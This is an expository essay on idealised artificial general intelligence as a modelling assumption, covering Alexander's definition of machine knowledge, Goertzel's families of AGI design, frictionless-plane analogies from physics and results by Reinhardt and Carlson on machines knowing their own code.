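# Idealised Artificial General Intelligence as a Modelling Assumption

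## What theorists mean by an idealised AGI

An idealised artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical machine that theorists define to study general intelligence without the complications of real systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. The idealised version also has properties that no physical machine has, such as unlimited memory. Research on such agents draws on mathematical logic and the theory of computation, and most of its results are theorems.

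In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the logician Samuel Allen Alexander assumes that an AGI is a machine that repeatedly reads sensory input from its surroundings and outputs English words, though he has no formal definition of AGI. The words depend only on the inputs so far, and a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) could compute them. He also assumes that the AGI understands and obeys English commands, so when told to give the value of 1 + 1, it replies "2" or something similar. It can also talk about knowledge without first settling what knowledge is, just as an ordinary speaker can say whether she knows that 1 + 1 = 2.

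In some respects Alexander's AGI is better than a person. A human told to recite the prime numbers until further notice would get tired and stop, and would probably make arithmetic errors before then. The AGI would go on forever without a mistake. Alexander grants that a real machine would run out of memory, or stop when the world ends. He deliberately ignores these limits, as computer scientists do when they give a Turing machine infinite tape and time.

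The requirement that the machine speak English is open to dispute. Alexander notes that some researchers apply the term AGI to systems that adapt or find patterns but cannot communicate, though he thinks these researchers are a minority. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) applies the term to any system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. The same survey reports that others look for human-level performance across many tasks, and that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questions whether the term still means anything. Alexander's method avoids some of this dispute, because a theorem about machines that meet his requirements holds for all of them, whether or not they are called AGIs.

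### The ideas from computability theory

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, where to move and when to stop. For example, two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of strokes: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. With enough tape, machines of this kind can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a physical machine cannot run every algorithm the model allows, because its memory and storage are limited. The assumption of an infinite tape means only that the machine never has to stop for lack of room. At any given moment it has used a finite stretch of tape, so nothing that Alexander's AGI does in its first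 million years takes infinite memory.

A machine is *deterministic* if the same history of inputs always produces the same output. In Alexander's example, some pocket calculators show 1 for 0⁰ and others show an error message, but each is deterministic because it gives the same answer every time. A deterministic machine can still answer "What did I ask you before this?" differently after different conversations, as it should, because its output can depend on the whole history of inputs.

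A function is *computable* if some Turing machine works out its value for every input and then stops. Whether a number is prime is computable, since a machine can try every smaller divisor. Alexander uses "deterministic machine" to mean both deterministic and computable, but something can be deterministic without being computable. A box that held a fixed, correct answer to every question of the form "Will this program ever stop?" would be deterministic, yet Turing proved that no Turing machine can answer all those questions (the unsolvability of the halting problem). Alexander's assumptions rule out such a box. They also rule out AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's uncomputable reward-maximising agent, which is probably the best-known ideal agent in the field.

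A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members one by one so that each one eventually appears. The programs that stop form such a set. They can be listed by running the first program for one step, the first two for two steps each, the first three for three steps, and so on, and writing down each program when it stops. Every program that stops will get onto the list. But a program that is still missing after a billion rounds may never stop, or may stop in the next round, and no general method can determine which. Alexander's example is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list the theorems by checking every possible proof, shortest first, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether that sentence is a theorem. Such a program would solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine stops exactly when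 Peano arithmetic proves that it stops (assuming, as Alexander does, that the axioms are true).

Alexander counts an arithmetical sentence as known to an idealised AGI if the AGI, commanded to enumerate all the sentences it knows, would eventually include it. The set of known sentences is therefore computably enumerable. A more obvious test would be to ask the AGI whether it knows each sentence, but the set of sentences that get a "yes" would then be computable. Alexander shows that an AGI which never says yes to a falsehood would then have to deny knowing some axiom of Peano arithmetic, or deny knowing a sentence that follows in one step from two others it claims to know. His definition needs the assumption that the AGI runs forever, because a machine switched off after a century would have listed only finitely many sentences, and the list would be little evidence of what else it could have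 added.

*Deductive closure* is the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) states it in its usual form: if the agent knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B. For example, an agent that knows that 91 is 7 times 13, and that this makes 91 composite, also knows that 91 is composite. A single step like this takes little computation, but with no limit on the number of steps, an agent that knows the Peano axioms also knows every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write down. Alexander argues that without this simplification, the noise and arbitrariness of what real knowers happen to know would hide the structure of knowledge.

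Alexander's commitment to closure varies between papers. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) assumes closure but adds that one should do so only in the idealised setting. In *Short-circuiting*, he presents it, along with three other axioms of knowledge, as a way to sort AGIs into those that satisfy it and those that do not, rather than as an assumption about what an AGI is. This is slightly at odds with his case against the yes-or-no test, which relies on the claim that an AGI should certainly be able to draw a one-step conclusion. Still, closure is less demanding when "knows" means "would eventually list". The agent only has to reach each theorem eventually, not have them all in mind at once, and an untiring machine that works through all the proofs in order would do so.

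### Goertzel's four families

Alexander describes his method as following the "universalist approach", a label he takes from the 2014 survey *Artificial General Intelligence* by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI. He quotes the survey's description of the approach as adopting an idealised case "similar to assumptions like the frictionless plane in physics", in the hope that what researchers learn from it will help them with realistic cases.

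Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, sorts AGI designs into four families, taking three from a 2008 survey by Włodzisław Duch and adding the universalist one. Symbolic designs, which go back to the 1950s, store explicit symbols that stand for things in the world and reason with them by rules. In emergentist designs, abstract thought is supposed to arise from simpler processes, such as the activity of a neural network or the mutation and selection of small programs. Goertzel puts large language models broadly in this family. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet achieved complex language processing by purely emergentist means, but withdrew that claim in 2023. Hybrid designs combine these methods. Later versions of the cognitive architecture Soar, for example, surround a symbolic core with neural networks that handle perception and action.

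Universalist designs start from an algorithm that would be extraordinarily intelligent given unrealistically large amounts of computing power, and treat feasible systems as specialisations of it. Goertzel traces the family to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on predicting sequences, which rests roughly on the idea that the shortest program that reproduces the data so far gives the best prediction. AIXI applies this idea to an agent that acts and receives rewards. The Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, tries to prove theorems about which actions, including changes to its own program, will earn the most reward. *The Artificial Scientist* (2021) also uses the universalist label, compares the approach with logicist and emergentist ones, and concludes that an artificial scientist would need a unified or hybrid approach.

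Goertzel named the universalist approach, but he builds hybrid systems. He co-designed OpenCog, a framework that runs symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods over one shared store of knowledge. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) lists it as the third in a line of projects, after Webmind, which began in 1997, and Novamente. A new version, OpenCog Hyperon, followed. In the same paper, he describes his work as driven more by theory than by experiment, but as drawing on several disciplines, whereas Hutter's is primarily mathematical. He also calls approximating ideal agents with systems that people could build "a worthwhile approach to practical AGI design". *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) reports that Nil Geisweiller, one of the project's lead developers, saw Goertzel's design from the start as essentially an approximate Gödel Machine.

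By 2023 Goertzel's doubts were about how far the theory was from practical use. Arthur Franz had shown that various practical machine-learning algorithms are special cases of the kind of program search that AIXI performs. Goertzel thought this was some of the more impressive work in the area, but "still a long way from deriving a practical AGI approach". He said that without extremely clever approximations, a universalist design would need a scale far beyond that of existing language models, and that such approximations would themselves be new approaches to AGI. The growth of models since then does little to weaken his point, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length, and searching all of them would take more computing power than any plausible increase could provide. If a system works mainly because of its approximations, it is also hard to say how much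 the ideal algorithm contributed.

### Two uses of one label

Goertzel's definition and Alexander's practice share a label but differ in substance. On Goertzel's definition, the researcher starts with a particular algorithm and wants to develop it into a working system. The algorithm is unrealistic mainly because it needs too much computing power. Goertzel notes elsewhere that, with near-infinite computing resources, a very brief program can produce a nearly optimal agent, and that how this mathematics relates to real-world intelligence "remains a subject of debate". The approach succeeds if somebody eventually derives a useful design from the algorithm.

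Alexander describes a class of machines by a few properties, without giving an algorithm that could be scaled down, and proves results about every member. One result is that no suitably idealised AGI can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. He compares a knowing agent to an intelligent system left in an empty room, without stimulus or reward, with nothing to do but enumerate theorems. He also suggests that an idealised AGI might serve as a stand-in for human cognition.

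Goertzel's doubts of 2023 therefore do not affect Alexander's theorems, which would hold even if no one ever derived a practical system from AIXI. Alexander still has to show that a conclusion about machines with all the properties he lists also holds, at least roughly, for machines that lack some of them. The proofs alone cannot establish this, and it may be true for some of the assumed properties but not others.

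Alexander makes the first six assumptions in the table when he describes an AGI. He adds isolation when he defines knowledge, and the last two only for particular results.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Deterministic: the same history of inputs gives the same output | Random choices and physical noise |
| Computable: a Turing machine could produce the outputs | Any process that no program can reproduce, and ideal agents such as AIXI |
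| Understands everyday English | Misunderstandings, and systems that adapt or find patterns but cannot communicate |
| Obeys every command | Refusal, deception and conflicting goals |
| Never tires and never slips | Boredom, lapses and arithmetic errors |
| Has unlimited memory and time | Full storage, the cost of computing, shutdown |
| Answers in isolation | New observations that change what the agent knows while it is still answering |
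| Deductive closure | The work of drawing conclusions, and conclusions the agent never reaches |
| Truthful: everything it counts as knowledge is true | False beliefs, including false beliefs about itself |

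## How physics uses the frictionless plane, and when such idealisations fail

Goertzel and Alexander compare their ideal cases to the frictionless plane, a sloping surface that offers no resistance to a body sliding down it. No such surface exists, but physics students learn about it early because it makes the motion easy to calculate and the answer is often nearly right. Physicists can also work out how large the error is, which is much harder to do for an ideal agent.

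### A block on a slope

Gravity pulls a block of mass m straight down with a force mg, where g is about 9.8 m/s². On a plane at an angle θ to the horizontal, the part of this force that acts along the slope is mg sin θ. The other part, mg cos θ, presses the block against the surface. Without friction, only the part along the slope accelerates the block, and dividing it by the mass gives an acceleration of g sin θ. At 30 degrees that is 4.9 m/s².

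Friction on a sliding block acts up the slope, and it is roughly proportional to the force that presses the surfaces together. The constant of proportionality, μ, is the coefficient of friction, which anyone can measure for a given pair of materials. The acceleration becomes

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

With μ = 0.1 and the same 30-degree slope, the acceleration is about 4.05 m/s², so the frictionless answer is about 21% too high. The block takes 0.99 seconds to slide two metres instead of 0.90. The error depends on the slope as well as the surface, because friction removes a fraction μ/tan θ of the ideal acceleration. For μ = 0.1, that is 17% at 30 degrees but only 6% at 60.

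Some results from the frictionless plane also hold for a rough plane, as long as the block slides. The acceleration is constant in both cases, so the distance grows with the square of the time. The mass cancels in both formulas, so heavy and light blocks accelerate equally.

A block at rest on a slope may not slide at all. Static friction matches the pull of gravity along the slope up to a maximum of μₛ mg cos θ, where μₛ is the static coefficient. If μₛ is greater than tan θ, gravity never overcomes it. The tangent of 30 degrees is 0.577, so a block with a static coefficient of 0.6 stays at rest on a 30-degree slope. Here the frictionless answer is wrong in kind, because it predicts motion and there is none. The formula corrected for friction applies only to a block that is already sliding down. With a sliding coefficient of 0.7, it gives an acceleration of about −1 m/s². That is correct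 for a block that somebody has pushed down the slope and that is slowing, but friction cannot drag a resting block uphill.

### Why scientists use false assumptions

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the name *Galilean idealisation* to the practice of making a problem solvable with simplifications that the scientist knows or suspects are false. He defended the practice on the grounds that scientists later improve the model by "gradually adding back the complexities", a step philosophers call de-idealisation. One of his examples was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses at length. Bohr used Newtonian mechanics for the electron, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which Bohr's did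 not, and it reduced to Bohr's for an electron much slower than light. Bohr's results therefore did not depend on that particular false assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes Galilean idealisation, which distorts the system, from Aristotelian idealisation, which leaves out properties that seem irrelevant. A calculation that leaves out the block's colour is incomplete but contains nothing false, whereas setting friction to zero is a distortion and needs to be justified.

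Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean idealisation from two other kinds, and Rohwer and Rice's *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) sets out how they differ. Scientists adopt a Galilean idealisation because the full problem is too hard for now, so it is justified only until mathematics or computers improve. A minimalist idealisation is meant to be permanent and keeps only the causes that make a difference. Boyle's law, for instance, ignores collisions between gas molecules, which don't affect its predictions at low pressure. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists build several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. The US National Weather Service, for example, uses three such models to make forecasts.

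Rohwer and Rice argue that a fourth kind is missing, using the Hawk-Dove game from evolutionary biology as their example. Two animals compete for a resource that adds V to reproductive success. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, and an injury reduces reproductive success by C, which is greater than V. Doves retreat if the opponent escalates. The population settles where both strategies do equally well, which happens when the share of Hawks is V/C. If V is 2 and C is 10, a fifth of the animals are Hawks. The biologists who devised the model wanted to know whether selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fights at all, and the model shows that it could. They were not trying to describe a real population, and the one in the model is infinite and asexual.

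Idealised AGI probably belongs with this fourth kind, since Alexander defines it without any particular machine in mind. But Hawk-Dove supports a claim about what is possible. Concluding that real machines *cannot* do something requires more of the idealisation, because a single real machine that doesn't meet the assumptions might be an exception to the conclusion.

Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization* (2019), challenge McMullin's defence by rejecting the picture of a scientist who starts with the whole truth, removes details, and can restore them later. Scientists usually start with a simple model and have no fuller one to return to. Luo and Chua accept this but think it defeats only a very demanding version of McMullin's view. Sommerfeld's model of the atom was still highly idealised, with a proton that had no internal structure, but it was good evidence about Bohr's model. Luo and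 Chua seem right, and their point helps the AGI theorist, who has no complete description of a general intelligence either but can begin checking an idealised model against a somewhat more realistic one.

### When the ideal case lacks the property

Adding complexities back gradually works only if nearly ideal systems behave nearly like the ideal one. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) shows that they sometimes do not. Norton defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system being studied, and an idealisation as a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one being studied.

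Norton's first example is a body of unit mass falling from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. If the resistance is k times the speed, the speed after time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)),

which is close to gt at first. To say that the speed is roughly gt is an approximation. To imagine a second body, falling in a vacuum at exactly gt, is an idealisation. How long the two stay close depends on k. With k = 0.1 per second, the ideal speed is 5% too high after one second and six times too high after a minute. The real body never exceeds g/k, or 98 m/s, while the ideal one gets faster forever. So a neglected factor can be negligible in a short run and decisive in a long one, which is a reason for care with agents that run without end.

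A trend in a series of systems does not always lead to an ideal system at the end of it. Norton shows this with simple shapes. As a sphere of radius 1 stretches into a longer and longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a long capsule. If a sphere expands instead, its ratio is 3/r, which falls towards zero as the radius r grows. But there is no infinite sphere, because every point in space is a finite distance from the centre. If the original sphere stretches into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the shape in the limit is again the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder's ratio is therefore about 15% too low for a very long ellipsoid, and lengthening the ellipsoid further does not remove the error.

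Physical laws can fail in the same way. Take a row of equal masses with springs between neighbours, all at rest. If the row is finite, it is deterministic and conserves energy, so it stays at rest. Norton proves that an infinite row can start moving by itself. Write xₙ for the displacement of mass n. With suitable units, the law for springs gives

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ″ + 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁,

where xₙ″ is the acceleration of mass n. Norton gives masses 1 and 2 the motion (1/t)e^(−1/t), which starts so gently that its speed, its acceleration and every further rate of change are zero at time zero. The formula then determines how mass 3 must move to drive mass 2, how mass 4 must move to drive mass 3, and so on. In a finite row this breaks down at the last mass, which has no neighbour to drive it. An infinite row has no last mass, so the motion obeys the law everywhere. Every finite row is deterministic, however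 long, and the infinite row is not. Physicists can restore determinism by adding a condition, such as a limit on how far the masses move. They choose the condition because they know how finite systems behave, and Norton's advice is that the finite case should win whenever the two conflict.

The same problem arises in logic when an idealised AGI lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic forever. No program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is on the complete list. At any finite stage, however, the list is finite, so a program can check for a sentence by reading the whole list. A result that relies on the undecidability of the complete list therefore does not automatically apply to a machine that runs for a finite time.

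### Ideals that set a standard

An idealisation can be a simplification, like the frictionless plane, or a standard that people can be blamed for not meeting, as when they contradict themselves. Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, calls the first descriptive idealisation and the second normative idealisation, which sets out what perfect rationality requires. Carr holds that these requirements apply to actual people, even though they fail to meet them. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, is more sceptical, and argues that many so-called norms of rationality are conveniences, much like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible.

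Even on Carr's view, getting closer to the ideal is not always an improvement. Carr gives an everyday example of how limits change what someone ought to do. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but if she is still an hour's journey away at twenty to six, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. In logic, moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make someone a far worse reasoner. Everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so a person with two contradictory beliefs who began to draw every logical consequence would end up believing every sentence.

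The difference matters for an assumption such as deductive closure. A capable machine that misses consequences of what it knows is evidence against the model if closure is meant to describe AGIs, but it merely falls short if closure is a standard. A theorist who switched between the two readings could dismiss any evidence against the model. Alexander's conclusions are about what machines can and cannot know, so they depend on the descriptive reading, and it is fair to check them as a physicist would check the frictionless plane.

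### Three questions for an idealised agent

Is there a known correction for what the model leaves out? For the plane there is μ. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, and Luo and Chua use the van der Waals equation to show how physicists check it:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

In the van der Waals equation, the constant a measures the attraction between molecules and b the room they take up. Both corrections become negligible at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists know where they can trust the simpler ideal gas law. A few assumptions about an idealised agent also have an obvious quantity to vary, such as the number of steps it may compute or the rate at which it makes errors, but "obeys every command" does not. Luo and Chua also warn that assumptions may be so entangled that nobody can relax one alone. Deductive closure and unlimited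 time look entangled, since the agent reaches every consequence only because it never stops computing.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon held that we can learn from an ideal case only if a system's behaviour gets closer to the ideal behaviour as the system gets closer to the ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition can fail. The block on the 30-degree slope meets it near zero friction, where each extra 0.01 on the coefficient reduces the acceleration by less than 2%. Further from zero, the behaviour changes abruptly. If the static coefficient drops from 0.58 to 0.57, the resting block starts to slide, accelerating at 1.5 m/s² if the sliding coefficient is 0.4. For an agent with deductive closure, the abrupt change may be very close to the ideal. If the agent knows the axioms of arithmetic and accepts "2 + 2 = 5" just once, it has a contradiction, and closure then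 commits it to every statement, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything.

Showing that a result also follows from different idealisations can rescue a model for which no correction is available. The first exact descriptions of black holes in general relativity assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained a singularity, a place where gravity becomes infinitely strong. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced it, but they had no practical way to relax the assumption gradually. In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that singularities occur without the symmetry, under much more general conditions, one of which is that energy density is never negative. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealisation, though no one had corrected the original model. They also point out that the meaning of "singularity" had shifted, from infinite curvature to paths through spacetime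 that come to an end. Similarly, if two models of agents with different assumptions both imply that a machine cannot know some fact about itself, the limit is less likely to be an artefact of either, provided that "know" means nearly the same in both.

An idealised agent does not have to meet all three criteria. The black-hole models had no correction and were still informative. A result would be worrying if it had no correction, changed abruptly near the ideal and depended on one particular set of assumptions. The philosopher John Earman's rule for physics would then apply: an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed.

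### The missing coefficient

The most serious objection to the analogy is that there is no measure of how far real AGI is from the ideal, whereas friction has a measured coefficient. Without such a measure, "approximately ideal" has no clear meaning, and the comparison with physics makes the AGI model seem better supported than it is.

Doubts about ignoring friction are older than the theory of friction. Van Dyck (2018), in *Idealization and Galileo's Proto-Inertial Principle*, describes how the mathematician Simon Stevin treated a body on a perfectly smooth, level surface. In 1586 Stevin concluded that the smallest force would set it moving, but he did not say what it would do next. He thought that impediments were inseparable from moving bodies and followed no common proportion from one body to another, so mathematics could not determine them and one had to measure each case. He was happy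 to idealise about bodies at rest because he could build a balance that came very close to the ideal, but he knew of nothing comparable for motion.

Galileo predicted how a body would move on a frictionless plane without having a theory of friction. Guillaume Amontons published the law that friction is proportional to load in 1699, more than half a century after Galileo's death. Galileo's idealisation was still justified, so a missing coefficient does not by itself make an idealisation unjustified.

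Galileo relied on experiments. In an early manuscript, from about 1590, he asked whether a sphere turning at the centre of the universe would keep moving, and left the question open. In 1592 he and his patron Guidobaldo del Monte sent an inked ball across a sloping surface, and its trace resembled a parabola or hyperbola. Later he found that bodies on inclined planes cover distances roughly proportional to the square of the time. On Van Dyck's reconstruction, which has to fill some gaps in the evidence, Galileo then combined the two findings. If the path is a parabola, the distance fallen grows as the square of the sideways distance. If the distance fallen also grows as t², the sideways distance must grow in proportion to t, so the sideways speed is constant. By 1607 he held that motion on a level surface lasts until something impedes it.

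In the same early manuscript, Galileo wrongly assumed that bodies falling without impediments would move at constant speeds that depended on their specific weight. He extrapolated this from the theory of floating bodies, and no experiment came close to showing it. He had no account of the impediments in either case, so the lack of one cannot explain why this idealisation failed and the other succeeded. The successful idealisation was tied to motions he could measure.

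The reply therefore works only in part. Like Galileo, AGI theorists may idealise before anyone has a theory of the gap between the ideal and real systems, but they need an equivalent of his inclined planes. This would be a range of real systems that differ, for example, in how often they slip or how long they can work, and some measurable behaviour that approaches the ideal as the slips become rarer or the working time longer.

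## The case for idealising: what any AGI could know about itself

Alexander idealises mainly so that one theorem can apply to machines that work in completely different ways. Scientists could take one AGI apart and discover that it keeps its knowledge in, say, Memory Bank 35. Alexander points out that a definition of knowledge based on this discovery would be useless for an AGI with no Memory Bank 35. His own definition refers only to what a machine would output in response to a command, so it fits any machine that understands and obeys the command. He wrote it partly because, when he told AGI researchers about theorems on what machines can know, they kept asking what it means for an AGI to know something.

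### Knowledge as a list

The definition covers sentences of *Epistemic Arithmetic* (EA), the language of Peano arithmetic with an added symbol K for knowledge. For example, K(1 + 1 = 2) means "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". Alexander's full command is "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know", and the AGI knows whatever it would eventually list in response.

Alexander argues that this definition is not circular, even though the word "know" appears in the command, because the AGI's response depends on how the AGI already understands the word, not on how philosophers define it. In his analogy, Bob privately defines "blurple" as the colour of the card that Alice would pick if he ran up to her with a red card and a blue card and demanded the blurple one. Alice has never heard the definition, so her choice cannot depend on it, and the definition is not circular. For the same reason, nobody can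 apply Alexander's definition to their own knowledge, though an AGI could apply it to other AGIs that it had built.

The definition lets the AGI decide what counts as knowledge. Alexander proves that an obedient AGI's list contains exactly what the AGI knows in its own sense of the word. If that sense is too loose, the list may contain falsehoods. Obedience matters because, under the definition, a machine does not know anything it leaves off the list.

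### Why a yes-or-no question is not enough

Alexander argues against the simpler yes-or-no test by proving that an AGI that never says yes to a falsehood would miss an axiom of arithmetic or a one-step inference.

1. Suppose that the AGI says yes to every theorem of Peano arithmetic. Pick any Turing machine and ask the AGI whether it knows that the machine halts. If the machine does halt, Peano arithmetic can prove it, because a proof can simply go through the machine's run step by step, so the AGI says yes. If the machine never halts, the sentence is false, so the AGI does not say yes.
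2. A Turing machine could compute the AGI's answers, so it could also solve the halting problem in this way. That is impossible, so there must be at least one theorem to which the AGI does not say yes.
3. Among the theorems it misses, choose one with the shortest possible proof, and call it B. Every line of a proof in Peano arithmetic is either an axiom or the result of combining two earlier lines, A and "if A then B", to get B.
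4. If B is an axiom, the AGI has missed an axiom. If not, B follows from two earlier lines, A and "if A then B". Both have shorter proofs than B, so the AGI says yes to both of them. It has therefore missed a conclusion that was one step away.

The proof does not show how long the missed sentence is. A machine with unlimited memory could store the right answer for every sentence of up to a million symbols, so its first failure would be on a longer sentence that nobody would ever ask about. The argument is a good reason not to define ideal knowledge by yes-or-no answers, but it does not predict a fault that anyone would notice in a real machine. Listing avoids the problem because the AGI never has to answer "no".

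### Four axioms of knowledge

Alexander takes four standard axioms of knowledge from the logician Timothy Carlson and restates them as claims about the list:

- **E1:** The AGI would list every logically valid sentence, meaning one that is true however its terms are interpreted, such as "if 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2".
- **E2:** If the AGI would list "if A then B" and would also list A, it would list B.
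- **E3:** Everything the AGI would list is true.
- **E4:** If the AGI would list A, it would also list "I know A".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes E3 as uncontroversial, since most philosophers accept that nobody can know a falsehood, but treats E4 as more open to dispute. In Alexander's version, E3 is not true by definition, because whether a machine would list only truths depends on how it works. He accepts that some AGIs might list falsehoods. He uses the same kind of translation to define an AGI's intelligence by the infinite ordinal numbers it can recognise.

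Simple machines show that the axioms are independent. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) describes a machine that lists nothing. It satisfies E3 because it never lists a falsehood, but it fails E1. A machine that lists every sentence satisfies E1, E2 and E4 but fails E3, because it lists "0 ≠ 0". A third machine lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Everything on its list is true, but the machine does not know that it is truthful, because the list does not include the general principle "if I know A, then A is true".

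### Knowing that one is a machine, and knowing which

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt proved that no machine can know its own code if it satisfies all four axioms, knows Peano arithmetic and knows that the axioms hold for it. Knowing its own code here means knowing of some particular program that the program lists exactly what the machine knows.

Alexander's 2011 paper has a short proof. Suppose the machine knows that it is program number e. A technique of Kurt Gödel's produces a sentence of arithmetic, G, that Peano arithmetic proves is true exactly when program e never lists it. The machine can reason as follows. If G were false, program e would list G, so the machine would know G. Everything the machine knows is true, so G would be true. Therefore G is true. The machine has derived G from things it knows, so by E1 and E2 it knows G, and program e lists G. But G is true only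 if program e never lists it, which is a contradiction.

The machine relies on its own truthfulness in only one step, "everything the machine knows is true". If it is truthful but does not know that it is, it cannot take that step, and no contradiction follows. G is then a truth that the machine never lists.

The proof also depends on the restricted language. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that K must attach directly to sentences, because under fairly general conditions a theory in which K applies to names or code numbers of sentences is inconsistent. EA therefore has no direct way to form the sentence "I do not know this sentence". A machine that knows its own code can still form it indirectly, because "program e lists sentence number n" is a statement of ordinary arithmetic. English has no such restriction, so an English-speaking AGI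 could state the paradox without knowing anything about its code. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks a paradox of this type gives strong reason to doubt that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical attitudes at all. Alexander's theorems avoid the difficulty by covering only what an AGI knows in EA.

A machine may still know that it is a machine without knowing which one, just as someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle has won without knowing which. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know both this and that it is truthful, and Carlson proved him right in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). The proof divides the machine's knowledge into levels, then collapses them into one, and it relies on deep results about infinite ordinals. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), the proof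 was difficult because Carlson's machines know that they are truthful.

Koellner quotes a remark of Gödel's, reported by Hao Wang, that a computer might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition. In that case, Gödel said, either we do not know the computer's exact specification or "we do not know that it works correctly". Carlson's machine is an example of the first possibility.

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs an example of the second. For each number n, he writes a set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, E1, E2, E4 and the claim "I know a sentence exactly when program n lists it", and adds that the machine knows all of these. For most values of n, the claim about program n is false. But some program lists everything that follows from the axioms for n, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that, for at least one n, that program lists the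 same sentences as program n. For that n, the claim is true. The other axioms are also true of the machine, so everything that follows from all the axioms is true, and the machine is truthful. The axioms leave out E3, which Reinhardt's theorem shows the machine could not know without contradiction.

This machine fails to list "if I know A, then A is true" only for sentences A that it never lists. If it lists A, it also lists the conditional, because the conditional follows from A. But it cannot list, for example, "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If it did, then since it already knows that 0 is not 1, it could conclude that it will never list "0 = 1", which amounts to proving that its own axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that.

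### From knowing machines to AGIs

Reinhardt and Carlson proved their theorems about "knowing machines", and Alexander gives a rule for applying such results to AGIs. Every suitably idealised AGI is presumably a knowing machine, but many knowing machines are not AGIs. If no knowing machine can have some property, then no idealised AGI can have it either. A proof that some knowing machine can have the property is only evidence that an AGI could, because that machine may not be an AGI.

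The logic of the rule is sound, but which AGIs it covers depends on what "suitably idealised" means. Reinhardt's theorem covers machines of any design that satisfy the axioms and know that they do, but Alexander does not claim that every AGI meets these conditions. The argument about yes-or-no questions comes closer to covering every AGI, because it needs only a deterministic, computable machine that answers the questions and never says yes to a falsehood.

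The evidence from possibility results is fairly weak. Alexander's code-knowing machine only lists the consequences of a fixed set of axioms. Its existence shows that logic and arithmetic do not prevent a truthful machine from knowing its own code, but it is little evidence about whether a machine that also learns from experience and talks to people could do the same.

A real AI system could store a complete copy of its own program and read any part of it without contradicting Reinhardt's theorem, so the slogan "a machine cannot know its own code" overstates the result. The theorem applies only if the system also knows that this program lists exactly what it knows, and that everything on the list is true. A system that has made mistakes, as all current ones have, would have good reason not to count itself as truthful, and the theorem would then not stop it from knowing its code. If it did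 list a falsehood, it would fail E3, and the theorem would not apply.

The reasoning that leads to G takes only a few steps, so a machine would not need unlimited running time to complete it. A real machine could still avoid the contradiction by shutting down first or by never putting the premises together. But it would do so only by failing to finish a short argument, and a more capable machine would be less likely to fail in that way.

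### The problem of logical omniscience

Together, E1 and E2 amount to deductive closure. Philosophers also call this *logical omniscience*, and many regard it as a serious flaw in formal theories of knowledge. Koellner points out that most logically valid sentences contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe, so no actual agent could even read them.

The problem goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book introduced the most common way of modelling knowledge. In Hintikka's model, a person knows a sentence if it is true in every situation consistent with what she knows. If every such situation obeys the laws of logic, any logical consequence of what she knows is true in all of them, so she knows it too.

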